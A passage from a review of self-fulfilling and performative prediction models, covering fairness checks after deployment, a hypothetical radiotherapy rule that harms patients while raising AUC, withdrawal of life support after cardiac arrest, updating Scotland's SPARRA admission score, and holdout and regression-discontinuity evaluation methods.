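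Choosing Γ therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for protection. Experts can't determine from the data how much protection is needed, so they have to judge how much the caseworkers knew. The calculation also becomes much harder as the dataset grows, because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of people. Edmonds and colleagues trained on 1,500 people at a time. With 30,000 calls, half of them uninvestigated, there would be about 450 million constraints, although they suggest a standard technique for adding constraints only as needed.

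### A fair model that becomes unfair

Past decisions can also distort fairness checks. Coston and colleagues imagine a class in which tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it, and everyone with a tutor passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

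Similarly, in the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when measured against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to get interventions that lowered their risk. The model was well calibrated for both Black and white families against estimates of what would have happened without an investigation.

Correcting the apparent unfairness can do harm. In the artificial data, one group was more likely to get treatment, and the counterfactual model was equally accurate for both groups when judged by outcomes without treatment. Coston and colleagues then applied a standard adjustment that equalises error rates on recorded outcomes. Before the adjustment, scores for people who would have had the event without treatment fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. Afterwards, they fell short by 0.58 in the group that got more treatment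 and 0.64 in the group that got less. The adjustment therefore made the model more likely to miss people in the group that was already getting less help.

A model that passes a fairness test on old records may fail the same test once people start using it. Mishler and Dalmasso give the example of a classifier that uses income to predict whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of doing so without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. Lenders at first approve 30% of them, so about 45% become homeowners. The classifier predicts that none of them will, which is right for 55% of men and 55% of women.

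Suppose lenders now use the classifier to find applicants who need help, and raise the approval rate to 90% for low-income applicants of one sex. About 76% of that group then become homeowners. The classifier's prediction is therefore right for only 24% of them, but it is still right for 55% of the other sex. By this measure the classifier has become unfair, although nobody's chances of becoming a homeowner with or without a loan have changed. The measured unfairness comes from lenders helping the group with lower average income.

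Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by potential outcomes, such as whether a person would become a homeowner without a loan. A classifier that is fair in this sense stays fair when approvals change, unless something else changes the potential outcomes.

Zezulka and Genin (2024) prove in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* that error rates generally change when decisions do, and that a fair classifier becomes unfair if those rates change by different amounts in the two groups. They describe the loss of fairness after deployment as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports.

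Zezulka and Genin are concerned that a fair score may not produce fair results. They used Swiss employment records from 2003, in which 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, to simulate offices that allocate places on training and job-search programmes by risk of long-term unemployment. Requiring the scores to meet either of two common fairness criteria left a larger gap between women and men in every version of the simulation. Without the requirement, women had higher scores and got more places on effective programmes. The criteria lowered women's scores, so they got fewer of those places.

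### The highest risk and the largest benefit

Zezulka and Genin estimate that, among the Swiss programmes, vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, whereas job-search programmes, which were much more common, raised it by about 3. A caseworker could not tell from an accurate risk score which programme to choose, and sending the person at highest risk to the wrong one could raise that risk further.

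Even with a single programme, the family at highest risk may not be the one that would benefit most. Suppose a service would lower one family's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 35% to 15%. An agency with one place left would choose the first family if it ranked by risk, E[Y(0) | X], and the second if it ranked by benefit, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. To estimate benefit, the agency must also estimate how families would fare with the service, which requires ignorability and overlap for the decision to provide the service too.

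Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, point out that prioritising people by risk protects the worst-off and that risk is easier to estimate than benefit, while prioritising by expected benefit can achieve more with limited resources. They want organisations to choose between the two openly instead of accepting whichever one is built into somebody else's tool. Risk is the natural basis for screening hotline calls, because the agency must respond to any child in danger. But that duty doesn't settle which investigated families should get a scarce service.

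Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, ask when predicting an outcome is the best guide to action. In one of their examples, college students may drop out because they work too many hours or because they lack the necessary mathematics. Suppose that a quarter of 1,600 students have each problem, that the two problems are unrelated, and that any student with at least one of them will drop out. Then 900 students have neither problem, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only mathematics and 100 lack both.

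A perfect prediction of dropout would flag 700 students. Tutoring all of them in mathematics would keep 300 in college, because the other 400 lack time. A mathematics test would flag only 400 students, and tutoring them would keep the same 300. The test predicts dropout less well because it misses the 300 students who lack only time, but it is a better guide to who needs a tutor.

They prove that, in models where every factor is either present or absent, a perfect outcome prediction is the best single measurement only if one action would work for everybody. Raji and colleagues give the example of an umbrella, which keeps people dry, so anyone deciding whether to take one only needs to know if it will rain. Few social services work the same way for everybody. The proof also assumes that the planner knows how every factor affects the outcome, so it explains why prediction can fall short but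 doesn't show a school how to find the right action.

Wisconsin schools use such predictions through the state's Dropout Early Warning System. In their review of prediction and intervention, Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perdomo and co-authors, which found that the system had weak or no effects on student success. The study was observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign schools or pupils to use the system, and unnoticed differences between pupils could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one.

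The result fits the college example, because a teacher can't tell from a dropout warning whether the cause is algebra, money or trouble at home. Another possible explanation is that teachers already knew which pupils were struggling, or that schools had no effective help to offer them.

Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University did better, raising graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested data and advising together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions, but students in the programme did get a specific form of help.

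Recommending the most beneficial action for each person doesn't guarantee that anyone will take it. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each job seeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

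## Palliative radiotherapy: how an accurate prediction can cause harm

A welfare agency that ranks families by risk may give its last available place to a family that would gain little from it. A hospital can make the opposite mistake by reserving treatment for the patients with the best prospects when those with the worst would gain more. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment can't cure the disease and has side effects, so experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people. The hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming that for them the treatment is worth the side effects.

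To find these patients, researchers train a model on the hospital's records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the hospital has stopped treating the only patients who benefited.

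The example comes without survival rates, so the ones below are invented, for 500 patients of each kind.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Survivors under the old policy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 200 | 100 |

The rule leads to 100 more deaths within six months but also raises the model's AUC. When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of those who died who had the lower one. Under the old policy, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours, which get the higher score, and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new rule, the shares are 300 of 400 and 400 of 600, so the AUC is 0.71. A hospital that monitored only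 the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

### When a model is self-fulfilling, and when it is harmful

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this can happen in a simple setting with one treatment, one outcome Y and one feature X with two values, such as slow and fast growth. Y = 1 can be something good, like survival, or something bad, like a heart attack. The old policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one. Under the new rule, doctors treat patients whose predicted chance of Y = 1 is above a threshold that lies between the two groups' predictions, so only one group gets treatment. The mix of patients stays the same.

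They call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new rule is at least as high as under the old policy, and harmful if the new rule makes the average outcome worse for either group. This use of "self-fulfilling" is broader than the everyday one. It includes a rule that changes nobody's outcome, and one that improves the outlook of patients already expected to do well.

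A model is harmful exactly when the rule takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting from it or gives it to a group that it hurts. Because the rule changes treatment for only one group, harming that group also worsens the average outcome.

A model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't lower the chance of Y = 1 in either group, and never self-fulfilling if it lowers that chance in both. The rule always treats the group with the higher predicted chance. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of Y = 1. If everyone used to get it, the lower group loses it and that group's chance falls. If no one did, the higher group gains it and that group's chance rises. Either way, the gap between the groups widens, which makes them easier to tell apart.

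None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on old records, so a high AUC in validation, even at a different hospital, can't show that a treatment rule based on the model will help.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention one such rule, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer. Doctors use it to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, for whom they expect treatment to be futile. Whether this harms those patients depends on how much they would have gained from treatment, which the score doesn't measure.

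### What a change in AUC can mean

In this simple setting, we can tell from the change in AUC whether the new rule helped if we know the old policy and which patients receive treatment under the new one.

| Patients treated under the new rule | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
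| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, and a preventive heart drug would usually belong in the last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of 500 high-risk patients and 10% of 500 low-risk patients have a heart attack when nobody takes the drug. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.66. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 15%. This prevents 75 heart attacks, but it also lowers the AUC to 0.56 because the two groups' rates are now closer. If the hospital abandoned the model because of its poor AUC, and doctors stopped prescribing the drug, the heart attacks would return.

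Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm where a hospital adopted a model without proper testing, not as a way to evaluate new models. Even then, AUC is an indirect measure, because a hospital that can calculate it also has the survival figures, which would show directly that survival with fast-growing tumours had fallen from 40% to 20%. Either comparison could mislead if something else, such as the chemotherapy, had changed in the meantime.

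### Why calibration should not survive a useful model

A calibration check would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy rule. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them now survive. But the heart model fails the same check, since it predicts a 30% risk of heart attack for a group in which only 15% have one.

The paper's second main result is about models that pass the check both before and after deployment. If π₀(X) is the share of a group that got treatment under the old policy and π₁(X) the share under the new rule, then

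change in E[Y | X] = (π₁(X) − π₀(X)) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

A model that is calibrated on the old records predicts each group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated after deployment, each group's outcome rate must be the same as before. So in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

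This claim goes too far if anything besides the predicted outcome matters. If the hospital had instead reserved radiotherapy for the patients most likely to die, there would still be 500 survivors and the predictions of 60% and 40% would still be right. But 500 people with slow-growing tumours would have avoided pointless side effects, which was the original aim. The forecast of deaths after hip and knee replacement can also stay calibrated and be useful, because surgery hardly affects those deaths.

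When calibration fails and nothing else has changed, the direction of the error shows whether using the model harmed or helped patients. Fewer survivors than predicted means harm, for example, while fewer heart attacks means benefit. A hospital that simply retrained the model would lose this information. The new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to justify withholding treatment.

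### How much depends on the simple setting

In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) also calculated the effect of deployment in a large set of artificial settings. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by anything from 0.4 to 2.5, and its effect could differ between the two groups by a similar factor. Some harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment, in a few cases by more than 0.1. This didn't require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. It also happened when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case in which the theory doesn't determine whether the AUC will rise or fall. The calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

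The table of harms and benefits depends heavily on there being only two groups. Suppose a hospital treats three groups: 20 patients with a 60% chance of survival, 100 with a 50% chance and 100 with a 40% chance. A new rule limits treatment to the first group. Survival falls from 50% to 20% in the second group but only from 40% to 35% in the third, because the treatment helped that group much less. The number of survivors drops from 102 to 67, and the AUC drops from 0.57 to 0.49 because the model now ranks the second and third groups in the wrong order. The hospital would conclude from the first row of the table that the rule had been beneficial.

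The assumption that doctors treated everyone or no one under the old policy also matters. Doctors usually treat some patients in each group, so a new rule may give more treatment to one group and less to the other. If the treatment works for both, the first group does better, the second does worse, and the gap between them widens. The AUC will then typically rise, whether the rule prevents deaths overall or causes more of them.

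The paper's central warning, that a model can keep a good AUC while its use harms patients, doesn't depend on either assumption. A single example is enough to prove it, and real hospitals offer more ways for it to happen than these assumptions allow. The calibration result also holds more generally, in a weaker form. If the mix of patients is stable and a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the average outcome at each score has not changed. But some patients with that score may have gained and others lost, if they differ in ways the model ignores.

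### Life support after cardiac arrest

The closest real setting is intensive care. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and doctors use reflexes, brain recordings and blood tests to predict whether they will recover. If they predict a poor outcome, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so the prediction appears correct in the records.

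In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction. A transformative prediction leads to the death of a patient who would have recovered. An operative one determines how and when a patient dies, but the outcome would have been poor anyway. No one can tell from the records which kind occurred, which makes tests look too reliable. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with a bad test result would recover if treatment continued. If doctors withdraw life support from 90 of the 100 without knowing who would recover, the records will show about one recovery, and the test will seem to be wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%.

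Keeping a new test's results from the treating doctors doesn't fully solve this. If the new test and an established one both wrongly predict that certain patients won't recover, those patients will die after doctors act on the established test, and their deaths will count as correct predictions for the new one. Many studies don't take even that precaution. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported that the treating doctors were unaware of the results.

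In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment. The share of all patients who could have recovered therefore lies between 26%, if none of these 1,431 could have, and 86%, if all of them could. These are worst-case bounds like those for jailed defendants, and they are too wide to guide decisions.

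To narrow them, 38 specialists working in small groups reviewed the 1,431 deaths and judged each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

| Specialists' judgement | Share of the 1,431 deaths |
|---|---|
| All put the chance below 1% | 36% |
| They disagreed about whether it was below 1% | 48% |
| All put it at 1% or more | 16% |
| At least one put it at 10% or more | 14% |

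The paper stresses that in 64% of cases at least one specialist saw a chance of recovery of 1% or more. But a case counts even if only one of its three or four specialists gave such an estimate, and the median estimate was below 1%. The specialists also knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so the problem under study may affect their judgements too. They recognised the patients who did recover when 30 such cases were mixed in, but nobody can check their estimates for those who died.

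Other evidence suggests that the problem is limited when doctors wait and combine several tests. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single tests were sometimes wrong, since 5 of 29 patients who went on to do well lacked certain basic reflexes in the first week. But nobody with two or more bad results in the first two weeks had a good outcome. With only 33 good outcomes, though, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors even if the true error rate among patients who do well were 3%. The study also left out patients who had life support withdrawn early, although their test results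 were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly.

*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* similarly reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis. Together, these studies make it unlikely that most withdrawals after careful testing end the life of someone who would have recovered, but they are less reassuring about early decisions based on a single test.

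All of this concerns doctors' predictions, and direct evidence that a deployed algorithm has caused such deaths is lacking. Ian Simpson, a biomedical informatician, said in 2025 that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use AI outcome predictions widely (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*). *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how an algorithm could cause such deaths, using a hypothetical model for rationing ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital requires 10% to offer ECMO. ECMO then improves, but because none of these patients receive it, no one finds out that they could now survive. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning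 in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) also describes how medical progress can turn a decision that was once right into a self-fulfilling prediction.

### Better estimates and better tests

Researchers building a model from such records have to decide how to count patients who died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn. Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, compared three methods on simulated patients with brain injuries, 27.5% of whom would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

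| What determined withdrawal | Count as poor outcomes | Leave out | Leave out and reweight the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six recorded features | 24.8% | 33.0% | 27.6% |
| One unrecorded feature | 22.4% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| A poor outcome was certain | 27.5% | 36.9% | 34.8% |

Reweighting, which uses the same inverse weights as in the child-welfare example, is nearly exact when the data include everything that influenced the decision. It is badly wrong when doctors withdrew life support only from patients who could not have recovered. The right method therefore depends on how good the doctors' predictions were, which is what researchers want to find out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that an algorithm should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. The results count against this suggestion, because without a correction for how those patients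 differed, it moves the estimate towards the "leave out" column, which is too optimistic in all three rows.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials to find out whether using a model helps patients. These trials give randomly chosen doctors or wards access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. They point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. In intensive care, a trial could show whether more patients survive on wards that use a model, but not which of the patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would have woken up.

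## Emergency admissions in Scotland: updating a score that doctors already use

Developers in Scotland have had to retrain SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that doctors were already using. It estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, on a scale from 1 to 99. About one in 14 Scottish residents had such an admission in the year to March 2022. Public Health Scotland calculates scores every month for about 80% of the population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer those at high risk extra care, such as closer follow-up.

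SPARRA dates from 2006. Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its formula stayed the same for the next decade. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) describes how Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 to replace it.

### From version 3 to version 4

Version 3 uses four logistic regressions, each for a different group of patients. Version 4 combines several machine-learning models, mostly sets of decision trees. The developers trained it on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. They took each person's medical history at up to three dates and checked whether the person had an emergency admission or died in the following year. This gave them 12,866,084 samples, 9% of which included an admission or death.

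On held-out data, version 4 had an average AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. This small difference matters more when GPs can help only a few people. The 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores included about 4,000 more who had an event than the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores.

The comparison may overstate version 4's advantage. Its developers counted deaths as events, whereas version 3 predicts only admissions, although deaths without an admission made up just 5% of events. A more difficult problem is that GPs could see version 3's scores throughout. If they prevented admissions among patients with high scores, version 3 would seem to have overestimated those patients' risk, and version 4 would learn to give similar patients lower scores. Version 4 was better calibrated where the two scores differed by more than 10 points. That could mean it is the better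 model, but the same result would appear if GPs had acted on version 3's scores.

The data can't separate these explanations. Every GP in Scotland could get access to version 3, so there is no comparison group without it. Scotland also doesn't collect GP records centrally, apart from prescriptions, so the developers could not see most of what GPs did in response to a score.

The developers recognised that replacing version 3 with version 4 could take care away from the people who had benefited from it. If a condition raises version 3's scores and GPs respond with closer follow-up, the condition may no longer look risky in the data used to train version 4. Ideally, they write, GPs would act on version 3's score, then look at version 4's and act again. Since that is impractical, they propose giving GPs the higher of the two scores. A patient with 40 from version 3 and 20 from version 4 would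 keep a score of 40. On recorded outcomes, this slightly worsens both AUC and calibration.

The proposal protects against underestimates but not overestimates. If better drugs have lowered a patient's untreated risk from 40% to 20% since 2012, the GP still sees 40% and may spend time on him that another patient needs more. The proposal also postpones the problem, because the training data for version 5 would reflect what GPs did with the combined score.

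It is unclear whether GPs are using version 4 yet. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues expected a national launch by 2024. But the Vallejos Group's undated project page, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, describes the launch as still to come.

### A score that undoes its own effect

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of an emergency admission, and extra care would reduce that risk to 20%. Doctors give extra care to anyone with a score of at least 30%, and the developers refit the score to the latest records at each update.

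| Version | Score | Extra care | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |

Each version fits its training records perfectly but is wrong by 20 percentage points once doctors start using it. The switch to version 2 causes 200 extra admissions, even though the patients and the treatment are the same.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens when developers keep replacing a score in this way. For people with given features, let ρₑ be the score in round e. Then

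ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁),

where h(z) is the risk that results when doctors see a score of z. A higher score prompts more treatment and so leads to a lower risk, which means that h slopes downwards. There is therefore exactly one score, z₀, that equals the risk it leads to.

They prove that if h′(z₀) ≤ −1, then unless the scores start at z₀, they never settle and end up alternating between two values. The condition means that, near z₀, each extra point on the score lowers the risk by at least a point. If doctors respond less sharply to a higher score, or their treatment has less effect, successive scores converge on one that correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors act on it.

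A score can be a bad guide to treatment even after it stops changing between updates. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with treatment. Suppose doctors give full treatment at a score of 60% and proportionately less below it, so that a score of z leads to a risk of h(z) = 50% − ⅔z. If each update sets the score to the risk that resulted from the previous one, the scores run 50%, 17%, 39%, 24% and 34% before settling at 30%. That final score is accurate, but the patient gets half the full treatment and has a 30% risk, compared with five-sixths and 17% under the original score. If doctors instead give full treatment from a score of 25% upwards, h has a slope of −1.6 below 25% and the scores end up alternating between 10% and 34%.

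These results assume that doctors always respond the same way to a given score and that nothing else changes between rounds. Liley and colleagues show that a better method of fitting the score doesn't solve the problem and can make the score perform worse in use. Refitting to new records is safe if nobody acts on the score, for example if surgeons use it only to tell patients what to expect.

Swings as large as those in the table are unlikely in Scotland. SPARRA's developers assume in one calculation that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If GPs prevented all of these among the people they helped, a 40% risk would fall to 32%. If GPs helped everyone with a score of at least 35, then after a simple refit, people with an untreated risk between 35% and about 44% would fall below the cut-off and lose their extra care. People at higher risk would keep theirs, but in a national programme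 the number who lost care could still be large.

### Why a successful tool looks inaccurate

The same problem affects monitoring, even if nobody retrains the model. Like the heart-attack model in the radiotherapy section, version 1 in the example would seem to overestimate risk twofold, because the care it prompted lowered patients' risk.

This makes overestimates hard to interpret in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Improvements in surgery and anaesthesia may explain much of this gap, but doctors acting on the predictions could produce the same pattern.

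Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, show how far measured accuracy can fall. They took the results of a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86 and simulated doctors responding to its alerts. In the simulation, some flagged patients who had gone untreated received treatment, which prevented some of their bad outcomes. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUC fell to as low as 0.24, although the model's predictions did not change. At that extreme, all the prevented events were among flagged patients, so most of the remaining events were among patients with lower scores.

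### Withholding the score from a random group

One remedy is to choose some patients at random and not calculate a score for them. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and the developers use the patients' outcomes to test the old model and fit the new one. Because the choice is random, this group resembles the rest of the population even in ways that the data don't record. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors may have had good reasons for not treating them.

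People in the holdout group go without whatever benefit the score brings. A smaller group means fewer people miss out, but it makes the new model less accurate for everyone else. As a rough calculation, suppose a holdout of n people loses a·n in benefit, and prediction errors cause a loss of about b·N/√n among the rest of a population of N. The total loss is smallest when n is proportional to N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large needs a holdout group only four times as large. The minimum total loss grows at the same rate.

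Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They argue that in a large enough population, any method with a lasting bias does more harm than using a holdout group, because its total harm grows in proportion to the population. Their proof assumes that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. If doctors ignore the score, a more accurate version helps nobody, but the holdout group also loses nothing by going without it.

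They call considering a holdout an ethical imperative, because the alternatives spread errors over the whole population. That argument is strongest before doctors rely on a score. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk.

Holding out 1% of the 4.8 million people in the Scottish data would give a holdout group of 48,000, about 4,300 of whom would have an event within a year. That should be enough to recalibrate version 4, though perhaps not to refit all of it. But the model uses up to three years of medical history, so for the first few years the holdout group's records would still reflect care prompted by version 3.

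### Adjusting the records for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require withholding scores from anyone. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without it, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would have deteriorated. Because of the alerts, doctors treat 80 patients instead of 30, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points on average. The 50 extra treatments prevent 25 events, so only 15 of the flagged patients deteriorate. The tool's precision seems to be 15%, but

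true precision = observed precision + events prevented / patients flagged = 15% + 25/100 = 40%.

The same adjustment raises recall from 15 in 35 (43%) to 40 in 60 (67%).

The analyst can't count prevented events, so the method estimates them from the share of patients treated before and after the tool's introduction and the average effect of treatment on the patients treated in each period. An analyst who thinks treatment lowers risk by 40 percentage points instead of 50 will estimate 20 prevented events and a precision of 35%. The error is smaller when the tool adds few treatments per alert.

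The researchers tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected precision was about 65% below its true value and the uncorrected recall about 40% below. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new test also prompted treatment. But the simulated doctors did not use information that only they could see, so the simulation guaranteed ignorability, which is the assumption most likely to fail with real doctors.

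The correction also assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. SPARRA meets neither condition, because GPs see the score itself, and it changes from month to month. Without central records of what GPs do, analysts also could not calculate how many people got extra care.

### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

If a hospital treats everyone whose score reaches a threshold and nobody below it, analysts can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below. Researchers used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study New York's new summons forms. Because the score alone determines who gets treatment, the hospital doesn't have to withhold treatment at random, and analysts don't need to know everything that influenced doctors.

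The usual version assumes a fixed model and threshold. If a hospital updates them using earlier patients' outcomes, one patient's treatment can affect the next patient's score, and a score of 18% in March may not mean the same as 18% in June. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues address this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025). They calculate the score each patient would have had under every earlier version of the model, then compare treated and untreated patients whose scores are similar under all of them.

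In one simulation, a heart-disease prevention programme had room for 30% of patients. The programme adjusted its referral threshold from a 10% risk to about 18%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8). The true increase was 24.7 points.

The design requires the hospital to follow the threshold strictly and keep every old version of the model. Nothing else that affects the outcome can change at the threshold. Even then, the design measures the effect of treatment only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit much less than those at very high risk. Developers could use the estimate in a correction like the one above, but they would have to assume the effect is similar for other patients.

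SPARRA scores don't automatically determine anyone's care, although they have sometimes come close to doing so. Thoma and colleagues report that GPs once had incentives to review patients with scores between 40 and 60, to find high-risk people they didn't already know about. If the incentive made GPs much more likely to review patients who scored 40, analysts could compare them with patients who scored 39.

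### Trials of the whole decision process

A trial can test the score together with everything doctors do in response. The simplest design shows doctors the score for a random half of their patients. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this design can give a misleading answer because it changes how doctors use the score.

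Their main example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw Public Safety Assessment scores only for defendants with even case numbers. People like to decide similar cases in similar ways, so a judge who sees a score half the time may ignore it. Suppose she would follow the scores only if she saw them in more than 60% of cases. The trial would show no effect, but if the court then showed her every score, she would follow them all.

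Raji and Liu describe two other ways in which one case can affect the next. Decision-makers may respond less if the tool flags more people than they can handle, or if they notice it making mistakes. A GP who prevents the admissions that high scores predicted could conclude that the scores were wrong and respond less to later ones.

Any design that randomises individual patients has this problem, including a holdout group. Randomising whole practices avoids much of it, because each GP then sees either all of her patients' scores or none. But patients at the same practice tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more patients. Researchers can also vary the share of scores each practice sees to test whether exposure matters, but that requires an even larger trial. For SPARRA, any such trial would have to last more than a year and measure other outcomes as well as admissions. SPARRA's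 developers point out that long-term steroid tablets for mild asthma would prevent some emergency admissions but cause unacceptable harm in other ways.

### From a score on the screen to treatment

A trial might find no benefit because GPs never opened the scores, or because they prescribed something that patients didn't take. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps between installing a model and treating a patient. A doctor may not use an available model, may consider its recommendation but decide against it, or may choose a treatment that the patient doesn't get.

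Average rates for these steps are not enough to predict the results. In an example in the paper, a model recommends treatment for everyone in two equal groups. Treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points in the first group and has no effect in the second. With 500 patients in each, doctors who follow the recommendation for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second prevent 90 events. If they instead follow it for 50% of the first group and 90% of the second, they prevent 50, although they follow 70% of recommendations overall in both cases.

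Hospital records often show only the final treatment. Even if it matches the model's recommendation, the doctor might have chosen it anyway, and a log showing that a score appeared on screen doesn't prove that anyone considered it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether doctors used the model, what they intended to do, what treatment the patient received and why any of these differed. Their framework is purely conceptual, and estimating a model's effect from such records would still require assumptions like ignorability. For SPARRA, most of this information would have to come from GPs' own systems.

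## Lending: predictions that change the default rate

In Scotland, a high score can prompt care that prevents the predicted admission, but in lending it can make the predicted event more likely. If a lender charges riskier applicants more interest, their monthly payments rise and they are more likely to default (stop repaying). A $10,000 loan repaid over five years costs about $212 a month at 10% interest and $265 at 20%. Someone who can afford $212 but not $265 will default at the higher rate. The lender's records will then seem to confirm the high score, much as a death after life support is withdrawn seems to confirm a poor prognosis.

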